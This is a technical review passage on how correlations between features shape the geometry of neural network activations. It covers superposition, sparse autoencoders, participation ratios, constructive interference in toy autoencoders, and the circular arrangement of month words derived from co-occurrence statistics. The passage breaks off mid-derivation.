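# Low-dimensional manifolds from feature correlations in neural network activations

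## What features, superposition and manifolds are

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input (in a language model, very roughly one position per word). In a large language model, an activation has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Many of the activations that real text produces lie near flat or curved sets that take far fewer numbers to describe. For example, activations for the months of the year can fall close to a circle. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks from their internal numbers, call such sets manifolds, often loosely. One suspected cause is that the properties of text a network represents are correlated. They tend to occur together, which leaves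 an activation less freedom to vary.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: that the text is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so that its value depends on the text alone. How a network records that value is then a separate matter, and the usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. Most later work starts from the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, its feature vector, and the activation x is roughly the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

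x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its feature vector. The hypothesis claims that features combine by addition and that the length of a feature's contribution represents its intensity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states these claims separately and distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features behave this way, from a strong version, in which all do. The weak version has good support, since simple linear readouts recover many features and adding a feature vector to an activation often changes a model's behaviour as expected. The strong version is false for at least some networks.

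A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the feature vectors overlap. A simple case is three features in two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three vectors of length one pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. They are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2.

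Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 1. The activation is then w₁, and its dot products with the three feature vectors are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The last two readings should be 0. They are wrong because of interference, which is the contribution that other active features make to the readout of a given feature. A ReLU, a standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the readings into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active, each with value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so only the two active features have positive readings, but these are half what they should be. If all three are active with value 1, the vectors sum to zero, so every reading is 0.

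Superposition of this kind depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active on any one input. Garg and colleagues found that if at most k features are active at once, the number of dimensions a linear readout needs grows roughly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A wide layer can therefore hold a very large number of rare features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that overlap between feature vectors does not determine whether the features can be recovered. Two rare features can share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that most work on superposition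 has assumed sparse and uncorrelated features. When features are correlated, interference between them can be constructive, meaning that it helps the readout.

### Correlation and principal components

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high on the same inputs. Writing E for the average over inputs,

Cov(f₁, f₂) = E[(f₁ − E f₁)(f₂ − E f₂)].

It is positive when the two features tend to exceed their averages together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The covariance of a feature with itself is its variance. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, with s₁ and s₂ for the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances):

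Corr(f₁, f₂) = Cov(f₁, f₂) / (s₁s₂).

Principal component analysis, or PCA, looks for the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. It gathers all the covariances into a matrix Σ and solves

Σv = λv.

Each solution v is a direction called a principal component, and its λ is the variance along that direction. Take two features with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. Their principal components are (f₁ + f₂)/√2, which carries 95 per cent of the variance, and (f₁ − f₂)/√2, which carries the other 5, so a single number captures most of the variation in both features. Often such correlations arise because a hidden variable, such as the time of year, makes several features rise and fall together.

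Such correlations are probably the norm in language. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) expect nearly every feature in a language model to correlate with some others.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of unknown feature vectors, one can try to recover the vectors from a large sample of activations. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 vectors.

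An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a long list z, most of whose entries should be zero:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c),

where Wₑ is a matrix and b and c are constant vectors, all learned in training. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from a dictionary of learned vectors d₁, d₂ and so on:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

One entry of z together with its dictionary vector is a latent. Much of the literature calls latents "features" as well, which invites confusion, because whether a latent matches a feature of the network is exactly what one would like to find out. Training minimises the loss

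‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The constant λ (unrelated to the λ of PCA) sets the balance between the two. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

An SAE depends on sparsity. In general, thousands of feature values can't be recovered from a list of 512 numbers, because infinitely many combinations would fit. If only a few of the values are nonzero, the problem can have a definite answer. The SAE therefore relies on the picture of superposition above, in which there are many features, each rarely active and each with its own direction. It also implicitly treats the features as nearly independent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies this assumption in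 much of the work with SAEs. No term in the loss refers to how one latent relates to another.

### Manifolds and their dimensions

In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks like flat space when you zoom in on any point. Up close, a circle looks like a line, and the surface of a ball looks like a plane. Interpretability researchers use the term more loosely for a smooth, possibly curved, low-dimensional set that activations lie near. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly convention" and partly hope, since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict definition.

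Three different numbers can claim to be the dimension of such a set. Consider a circle of radius r in the activation space of a model with 4,096 numbers per activation:

x(θ) = p + r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v).

Here p is the centre, u and v are two directions at right angles, and the angle θ goes once around the circle. The activation space has 4,096 dimensions. The circle lies in a flat subspace with 2 dimensions, a plane through p. The circle's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, is 1, because θ alone is enough. PCA applied to points on the circle would give 2, because it counts only flat directions.

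The dimension of the flat subspace can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. Adding terms in cos 2θ and sin 2θ along two new directions makes the curve span four dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is still 1. Bhalla and colleagues sometimes use "ambient dimension" for the dimension of the flat subspace, whereas a mathematician would normally mean the dimension of the whole space, which is 4,096 here.

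Feature geometry and the cloud of activations are easy to confuse when both appear in the same scatter plot. Feature geometry is the arrangement of the feature vectors relative to one another. The cloud of activations is the set of points that actual inputs produce, and it depends on both the feature vectors and which features are active together. In the triangle example, suppose the first two features always occur with equal values and the third never occurs. The feature vectors still form a triangle, but every activation lies on a single line.

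In the opposite case, the activations trace a circle even though the feature vectors don't form one. This happens if two feature vectors are at right angles and their feature values are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, where θ is uniformly distributed over all angles. The correlation between these features is zero because correlation measures only linear dependence, and they depend on each other along a curve. Anyone who claims that correlation produces manifolds has to allow for this, since a table of correlations can miss a relation that completely determines the shape.

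### How manifolds entered interpretability

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into a few dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. In some runs, they correlated features by grouping them into sets that were always zero or nonzero together. Given enough room, the networks learned orthogonal vectors for correlated features. With less room, they placed the vectors side by side, and with less still, they merged them. For a correlated pair a and b, the network kept (a + b)/√2 and dropped (a − b)/√2, as PCA would. In an experiment with three such pairs, the vectors of very rare features formed a hexagon, with the two members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more common, the vectors in each pair gradually merged.

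Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition trade off, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition. They said they had no general theory of such arrangements. Their experiments were also narrow. Bricken and colleagues later noted that the correlations covered only whether features were active, not their values when active. Prieto and colleagues add that every principal component in that set-up carried substantial variance, whereas in real text a few components carry much of it. Keeping only a few components therefore loses far more of the variance in the toy model than it would on text.

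The idea that features themselves might form a continuum came the following year, when Chris Olah and Josh Batson described a toy model of it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal research notes. A finding about vision networks motivated them. A network could record a curve's orientation with two neurons, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, but researchers had found about ten, each responding to its own range of orientations.

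Olah and Batson spaced a large number of features evenly around a circle. For each data point they drew a random angle θ and a magnitude m, and gave the feature at angle φ the value

m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ|/ℓ ≤ π/2, and 0 otherwise.

The length scale ℓ controls how far activity spreads to neighbouring features, and therefore how strongly neighbours correlate. As they varied ℓ, they saw what they called "emergent discretization", in which the network represents a continuous family with separate units. They wondered whether this might be what people mean by features, though they warned that the effect at the smallest length scale could be a failure of training.

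In 2024 the idea acquired examples from a real language model. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) extended the definition of a feature to several dimensions and showed circles of weekdays, months and years in GPT-2 small. Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had run together two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale linearly, and that the second mattered more. (*Toy Models of Superposition* had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, which never appeared.)

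In Olah's revised account, a feature can be a whole manifold if each point on it can be scaled up and down, so that the manifold shrinks to zero as the feature fades. Each of the infinitely many points then behaves like an ordinary feature with its own direction. Olah suggested continuity as a reason to call this one manifold rather than a set of features that happen to occur together. For example, it would be some evidence for a manifold if the representation of midnight on Tuesday lay between those of Tuesday and Wednesday.

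Jake Mendel drew a more radical conclusion the same year, arguing that feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis. If an SAE worked perfectly, we would know what every feature meant and when it was active. We could then build a replica of the activation space by giving each feature a random direction, nearly orthogonal to the others. The superposition hypothesis requires only that interference stay small, so by that standard the replica should be as good as the original. But the replica would lose the order of the weekdays around their circle and the tendency of related features to lie near one another, and later layers may well rely on both.

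A table of the overlaps between all pairs of feature vectors would recover their arrangement, up to a rotation, but it would not explain why they are arranged that way. Sharkey and colleagues list unexplained feature geometry among the limitations of SAEs. They think a plain list of features may still be enough if only local relations between features matter, but SAEs may have a fundamental problem if the whole arrangement matters.

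Two questions remain open. The first is whether correlation produces these sets. A circle of months could come from features that rise and fall with the seasons, but it could also come from a calculation the network performs on dates. The second is whether the sets explain the latents that dictionaries learn. An SAE trained on activations that lie near a curve can still return latents that people can name, but the curve may be either the reason for this or an obstacle to it.

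## How correlated features lower the dimension of activations

Put the feature vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W. The additive picture of an activation then becomes h = Wf, where f is the list of feature values and h is the activation. Suppose there are n features and m dimensions. Subtracting the averages gives h − E h = W(f − E f), so the covariance of the activations is

Cov(h) = E[(h − E h)(h − E h)ᵀ] = WΣWᵀ,

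where Σ is the n-by-n covariance matrix of the features. The rank of a covariance matrix is the number of independent directions in which its points vary at all, and multiplication by W can't create new ones. So the rank of WΣWᵀ is at most the rank of Σ. Wherever the network has placed its feature vectors, the activations lie in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than the feature values need.

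Suppose that 1,000 features respond linearly to three underlying variables, so that f = a + Bz, where z is a list of three numbers. Each activation Wf is then Wa + WBz, a fixed point plus a combination of three fixed vectors. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the activations vary along only three.

### Counting dimensions that are nearly empty

Real features are less tidy. Each one varies a little for reasons of its own, so Σ usually has full rank and the bound excludes nothing. Neuroscientists, who have the same problem with recordings of neurons, often use a softer count called the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, then

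PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

When D of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D, the same as the rank. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that if one more eigenvalue is tiny instead of zero, the rank increases by one but the participation ratio barely changes.

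The formula doesn't require finding the eigenvalues. Their sum is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix, and the sum of their squares is the sum of the squares of all its entries. Take n features with the same variance s² and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The numerator is (ns²)². The denominator has n diagonal entries that contribute s⁴ each and n(n − 1) others that contribute ρ²s⁴ each. Therefore

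PR = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, derived this result for neurons in the taste cortex of rats, but it depends only on the covariances and so applies equally to features. With 100 features and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 100/9.91, or about 10 effective dimensions. As n grows, the participation ratio approaches 1/ρ², so further features soon add almost nothing:

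| Correlation ρ | PR of 100 features | PR of 10,000 features | Limit, 1/ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |

Activations with "10 effective dimensions" can have most of their variance outside the first ten principal components. If the 100 features have variance 1, the covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 30.7 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.7. The first ten components then explain only 37 per cent of the variance, and it takes 58 to reach 70 per cent. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a number of components equal to the participation ratio typically explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, and Mazzucato and colleagues found 80 to 90 per cent in their own recordings. The formula doesn't guarantee that other data will show the same pattern. In the example, the ratio is low because one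 direction has far more variance than any other, although the other 99 together hold most of the total.

It is also unrealistic to assume that all pairs of units are equally correlated. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* gives a formula for unequal correlations. As the number of units grows, the dimension approaches the square of the mean variance divided by the mean of the squared covariances. If the variances are equal, this is 1 over the mean squared correlation, so negative correlations lower the dimension as much as positive ones of the same size. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* splits the effect into a part from the average covariance and a part from the spread around it. Correlations that average to zero can therefore still lower the dimension if they vary enough from pair to pair.

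In language, most pairs of features probably have little to do with each other. If the typical size of a correlation is 0.01, the limit on dimension is 10,000, which is more than the layer's 4,096 dimensions, so correlation does little to lower the dimension of the activations as a whole. Mazzucato and colleagues also derived a limit of Q/ρ² for Q groups of features with correlation ρ within each group and none between groups. A thousand topics with an internal correlation of 0.3 could therefore fill about 11,000 dimensions, although no single topic could fill more than about 11. Low-dimensional sets are thus more likely to be found within groups of related features, such as the months or the vocabulary of a sport, than across a whole layer.

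These figures all describe Σ. The bound on the rank also applies to the activations, but the participation ratio does not necessarily carry over. For example, suppose the features represented by the three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane have equal variances s² and equal positive correlations ρ. These features vary mainly by rising and falling together, but their vectors sum to zero, so this shared variation has no effect on the activation. The covariance of the activations is 3/2 · (1 − ρ)s² times the identity matrix, so stronger correlation shrinks the cloud of activations but leaves it round for any ρ below 1. How much correlations lower the dimension of the activations therefore depends on where training puts the feature vectors.

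### Why correlation alone gives flat sets

Covariance alone cannot show that activations lie on a curve. If θ is uniformly distributed, the coordinates of a circle, cos θ and sin θ, are uncorrelated. They have the same covariance matrix as two independent normal variables with variance 1/2, and therefore the same participation ratio, 2. But the normal variables form a round blob in the plane rather than a circle.

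Twelve artificial month features show how the work divides. Let feature k have the value cos(θ − φₖ), where φₖ is the angle of month k on a clock face. Neighbouring months then have a correlation of 0.87, months three apart have none, and opposite months have −1. Since

cos(θ − φₖ) = cos φₖ · cos θ + sin φₖ · sin θ,

all twelve features are linear combinations of two quantities, and Σ has rank 2. Correlation therefore explains why the activations lie in a plane. They lie on an ellipse or circle within that plane for a different reason, namely that a single angle determines both quantities. If independent normal variables replaced cos θ and sin θ, every correlation among the twelve features would stay the same and the activations would spread over the whole plane.

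Correlation between features can change which arrangement of feature vectors works best, which can put them on a circle even when the activations don't lie on one.

### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues studied this with the same kind of autoencoder as the toy models of 2022. It reads the features back from h with the transpose of W, a bias and a ReLU. The reconstruction of feature i is

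f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ),

where Σⱼ≠ᵢ denotes a sum over all the other features. The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference.

If the features are sparse and unrelated, the interference carries no information about fᵢ. The network then performs best when ‖wᵢ‖² is near 1, so that the signal comes through at full strength, and the overlaps are small or negative. A negative bias and the ReLU remove most of the remaining interference.

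Strong correlations change this. Leave out the ReLU for the moment, and measure every feature from its average. The best W then makes WᵀW the projection onto the top m principal components of the features. If the rank of Σ is at most m, nothing lies outside these components and the reconstruction is perfect. Rearranging the equation for f̂ᵢ gives

interference on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ.

The interference is a multiple of the value the readout should return. For the twelve cosine features in two dimensions, each feature vector has a squared length of 1/6, so a month's own signal supplies one sixth of its reading and the other eleven months supply the remaining five sixths.

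Shi and colleagues show that if n features are uncorrelated and each has variance s², any linear readout from m dimensions leaves a total squared error of at least (n − m)s². Twelve uncorrelated features represented in a plane would therefore lose at least ten twelfths of their variance. The twelve cosine features lose none because they are correlated and vary only within a plane.

The projection's second advantage is that its weights are smaller. Weight decay is a common training method that continually shrinks a network's weights, in effect penalising the sum of their squares. A network that filters out interference needs a feature vector of about unit length for each of the n features, so its squared weights sum to about n. For the projection onto m components, the sum is exactly m. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 1,000. Weight decay therefore favours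 the projection when both solutions reconstruct the features about equally well. When Σ isn't close to low rank, the projection loses information, and the outcome depends on how strong the weight decay is.

Real text falls in between, with some variance outside the top m components. This variance causes errors, including false readings for absent features. Prieto and colleagues argue that the two mechanisms can then work together, with the feature vectors arranged so that most interference helps and the ReLU removing some of the rest. They also caution that the overlaps reflect correlations in the training data, so the interference no longer matches the signal when features combine in unusual ways.

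### Twelve artificial months

Their first experiment used twelve binary features, one for each month, with a cyclic correlation. For each sample, they picked a month, added a little noise to its angle to get θ, and turned each feature on with log-odds β cos(θ − φₖ) + b, where φₖ is the angle of feature k's month. At the default settings of β = 5 and b = −2, the feature for the chosen month is on about 95 per cent of the time, a feature three months away about 12 per cent, and the opposite feature about 0.1 per cent. Given θ, the features are independent, so θ is the only source of correlation.

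They trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU, varying the bottleneck m, the number of dimensions into which the features must fit. The linear autoencoders captured the top m principal components, as theory requires. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoders did much the same, and their feature vectors reproduced the circle. With six to ten dimensions, the feature vectors instead formed antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. Six dimensions are exactly enough for six such pairs, and the ReLU can separate the two features in a pair as long as they are rarely active together. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction, and no trace of the cycle remained in the weights.

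Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment with correlations that followed a figure of eight and a sphere. Again, the two kinds of autoencoder gave similar results at two and three dimensions but different results at higher dimensions.

The correlations were the same at every bottleneck size, so correlations alone can't determine the feature geometry. The features formed a circle only when the bottleneck was too small for the alternative arrangement.

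### Bags of words from Wikipedia

Researchers choose the correlations between artificial months, so Prieto and colleagues turned to WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, for realistic ones. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each sample is a "bag of words", a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that ignores word order and counts. They used about 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation. The features are known in advance, since each one is the presence of a particular word, but their correlations come from real text.

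In an autoencoder with 200 dimensions, the feature vectors formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports. At 800 dimensions, the clusters weakened without weight decay but reappeared with weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight norms.

In the text, January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and PCA applied to the twelve month columns of the data already gives a circle. The twelve month feature vectors learned by a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions also formed a circle, and the vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they tend to appear with. When "December" and "Christmas" occur together, "December" raises the value read out for "Christmas", but when all twelve months occur, as they might in a long chronology, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

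This is a circle of feature vectors, and activations need not lie near it. A sample containing both January and July, for example, combines vectors from opposite sides of the circle. Each month in this model has a single direction, and compression alone arranges the twelve directions in a circle, so the circle doesn't require a feature with more than one dimension. Prieto and colleagues conclude that such circles, including those found in language models, are not necessarily evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

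To check whether recovering the months required the ReLU, the researchers trained a separate linear readout, which recovered them with an R² of 0.98. (R² is the share of a feature's variance that a readout recovers, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) No two months had perpendicular vectors. The researchers call this linear superposition, meaning that the feature vectors overlap but a linear readout is good enough. However, a frequent word with nearly a whole dimension to itself would also pass this test if its vector overlapped slightly with some others. A high linear score shows that the readout doesn't need the ReLU, but not whether interference improves the reading.

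The band names are better evidence on that point. "Beatles" and the surnames of the four members are too rare to get dimensions of their own. The autoencoder barely reconstructed these words when each was the only word in the input, with an R² near zero, but R² was above 0.5 in real samples. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained it. "Christmas" showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Its reconstructed value was about 0.2 instead of 1 when it stood alone, and context improved it in 81 per cent of samples. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears alongside words like "barometric", context helped in every sample.

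An autoencoder that registers "Beatles" mainly when related words are present is reconstructing the word partly from those related words. The negative bias and the ReLU limit false positives in texts that contain the related words but not "Beatles", but they also weaken the output for "Beatles" when it appears in an unexpected context.

A model with 800 dimensions used both mechanisms across its vocabulary of 10,000 words. With an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition. Another 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition, meaning they reached the threshold only with the ReLU. The remaining words, about 5,400, were in neither group, presumably because the model reconstructed them too poorly. The threshold is lenient, since a readout can reach it while missing half of a word's variance.

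Words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still formed sensible clusters. With only 200 dimensions, the science words split further into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder projects a rare word onto directions the word shares with related words before it has the capacity to represent the word itself. An orderly arrangement of feature vectors is therefore weak evidence that a network represents each feature accurately.

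As the bottleneck widened, the order disappeared for some words before others. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals by measuring how much the vectors within each group overlapped. Both groups were ordered at small bottleneck sizes. At a larger size, the months' vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, while the numerals' vectors still formed an ordered curve. The months are more common words, so the model gains more by separating them. A network's geometry may therefore reflect the correlations within some groups of features but not others.

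Longer blocks of text had the opposite effect, reducing the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance. This happened even though longer blocks put more active words into each sample, which should make superposition harder. A linear readout also reproduced more of what the ReLU autoencoder did. Both changes fit the covariance argument, since longer blocks give related words more chances to appear together.

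### Agreement between training runs

If correlations shape feature geometry, networks that start from different random weights should arrange their features similarly when they train on the same correlated data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, while studying why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. They trained small linear networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The case they illustrate has seven classes and a two-dimensional bottleneck.

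Researchers trained neural networks under three conditions. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, inputs came in pairs that switched on together. In the third, a random phase set the probability that each class's inputs were active, so neighbouring classes in a cycle tended to be active at the same time. For each condition, the researchers compared 45 pairs of training runs by the angles between their feature vectors. With independent inputs, the arrangements varied widely from run to run. Paired inputs led to perpendicular vectors within each pair but left the other angles unconstrained. The cyclic correlation produced almost the same arrangement every time, up to a rotation, with the classes in cyclic order.

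Stevinson and colleagues propose that features which are often active together end up arranged so that they interfere with each other least, which is the opposite of the explanation for the bags of words. The two accounts are compatible if which one applies depends on the task. An autoencoder has to return the value of every feature, and interference from a correlated feature is useful evidence about that value. The classifiers in their study had to tell classes apart, and evidence for one class that also counts towards another makes that harder. In both cases correlation narrows the choice of arrangements, but it doesn't determine whether related features end up close together or at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues describe it as an open question whether networks suppress interference or use it constructively.

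They found similar agreement in image classifiers. When the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, were compressed into two dimensions, the overlaps between class vectors had a correlation of 0.99 across training runs. The correlation was 0.80 with ten dimensions. The cat vector lay closer to the dog vector than to less similar classes. Each image has only one label, so cats and dogs never occur together as labels, and the agreement likely comes from the visual features they share.

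Another test used a classifier with a 384-dimensional final layer and no deliberate bottleneck. As Stevinson and colleagues raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2, the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance fell from 29 to 6. Six is smaller than the number of classes, so strong weight decay can create a bottleneck in a network built without one.

### What the spectrum of the weights adds

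The experiments so far describe feature geometry by comparing pairs of vectors or by drawing them in two dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes analysing all the vectors at once, through the eigenvalues of the matrix F = WWᵀ. If the features were uncorrelated and all had variance 1, Σ would be the identity matrix, and the covariance of activations, WΣWᵀ, would equal F. So F describes the shape that the feature vectors alone would give to the cloud of activations, without any correlation between features.

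Renumbering the features reorders the table of their pairwise overlaps but doesn't change F. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, the features "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. F has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane, where three features share two dimensions, and 2 on the axis, where two features share one. Features in different eigenspaces (subspaces that belong to different eigenvalues) don't interfere with each other.

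For each feature, the method gives the fraction of its vector's squared length that lies in each eigenspace. This shows whether the feature interacts with one self-contained group or with many. To see when the groups separate cleanly, Ivanov and colleagues use a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has Dᵢ = 1, and each corner of the triangle has 2/3. The total over all features can't exceed the rank of W. They prove that when the total reaches this limit, every feature vector lies entirely within one eigenspace, and the vectors in each eigenspace spread evenly over its directions. Across 3,200 training runs of the standard toy model, with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the total was close to the limit, though a few features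 were spread over several eigenspaces when sparsity was high. The theorem thus accounts for the triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes that earlier work had catalogued by eye.

The method reveals less about why the shapes arise. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, between unrelated features that share space because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, which reflects a real relation such as the order of the weekdays. The eigenvalues can be the same for both. "Heads" and "tails" stored in opposite directions give the eigenvalue 2, and so would the unrelated features "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" if a network stored them that way. Distinguishing the two kinds of interference requires data on which features occur together.

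The spectrum of F also may not reflect the geometry that correlation produces. In the projection solution of Prieto and colleagues, every nonzero eigenvalue of F is 1, so the ring of months shows in the overlaps between feature vectors but not in these eigenvalues. Ivanov and colleagues have verified only in toy models that the total reaches its limit, and the features in their main runs were equally sparse, equally important and uncorrelated.

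### From autoencoders to language models

The bound on the rank of the activations holds for any layer that adds up feature vectors, including those of a language model. Constructive interference, however, is a claim about what training does, and most of the evidence for it comes from networks trained only to reproduce their input. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one), which doesn't require recovering every word of the last 20 paragraphs. Its features also aren't known in advance, so nobody can check their correlations or count how many a layer has to represent. That count matters because the circles in the autoencoders disappeared once there were enough dimensions for the features.

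Prieto and colleagues also ran two tests under more realistic conditions. They repeated the main results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the days of the week formed a circle. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with weight decay on WikiText-103. It too developed clusters of related words and a ring of months. However, its task was to list all the words that had appeared so far in the text. This task, much like the autoencoder's, rewards recording which words occur together.

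The training objective can change the geometry even when the features stay the same. Shi and colleagues point to a toy model with a quadratic loss in which many features share one large block of dimensions, whereas the ReLU model forms small separate polygons. They advise interpreting any shape together with the objective and the distribution of the features. Some circles do not come from correlation in the data. For example, networks trained on modular addition form circles because their calculation requires the sine and cosine of an angle.

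The autoencoders also use the same vectors to write and read features. In a language model, a later layer can read a feature along a different direction from the one an earlier layer used to write it. Interference then depends on how much the direction used to read one feature overlaps with the vectors of the other features. Two feature vectors that lie close together may interfere strongly in one later layer and hardly at all in another, so the feature vectors alone can't show that their interference is constructive.

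## Why words that share a season or a date form circles and curves

The ring of months in the bag-of-words autoencoders was an experimental result, and the argument about constructive interference doesn't determine its exact shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives the shape from counts of which words occur near each other. The derivation applies to word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that assigns one fixed vector to each word. The vector for "January" acts as a feature vector for the presence of that word, so the theory describes feature geometry. Whether the activations of a large language model follow the same curves has to be tested experimentally.

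### From word counts to vectors

The best-known embedding method, word2vec, slides a window along a large text. It pulls together the vectors of words that share a window and pushes apart those of unrelated words. Let Pᵢ be the probability that a word drawn from the text is word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a pair of nearby words is i and j. Define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The numerator is a covariance, which measures how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. The denominator keeps every entry between −2 and 2. The entry is 1 for two words that occur together three times as often as they would by chance, 0 for independent words, and −2 for words that never occur together.

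Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese showed in 2025 that word2vec comes close to finding the vectors whose dot products wᵢ · wⱼ best match the entries Mᵢⱼ. With d dimensions, the best vectors use the d largest positive eigenvalues of M. Each eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector v give one coordinate, which for word i is √λ times entry i of v.

If there are enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly, the dot products among the twelve months are the 12-by-12 block of M for those words. The eigenvectors of that block give the principal components of the months. Most groups of words require a computer to find these eigenvectors, but the months are regular enough that we can find them by hand.

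### The circle and its harmonics

Karkada and colleagues assume that only the time between two months determines how often they occur together, relative to chance. January and February should then have the same entry in M as November and December. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change their entry.

Under this assumption, each row of the block is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moving round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Write C(d) for the entry of two months that are d months apart, so that C(d) = C(−d). Now multiply the matrix by a vector whose entry for month j is cos(2πnj/12), where n is a whole number. Entry j of the result is

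Σ C(d) cos(2πn(j + d)/12) = cos(2πnj/12) · Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/12),

where the sums run over the twelve values of d. (Expanding the cosine also gives a sine term, but its contributions from d and −d cancel.) The result is the original vector times a number, so the cosine is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

λₙ = Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/12).

The same steps work for sin(2πnj/12) and give the same eigenvalue. If θ is the angle of a month on a clock face, then its vector, measured from the average month, is

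√(2/12) · (√λ₁ cos θ, √λ₁ sin θ, √λ₂ cos 2θ, √λ₂ sin 2θ, …).

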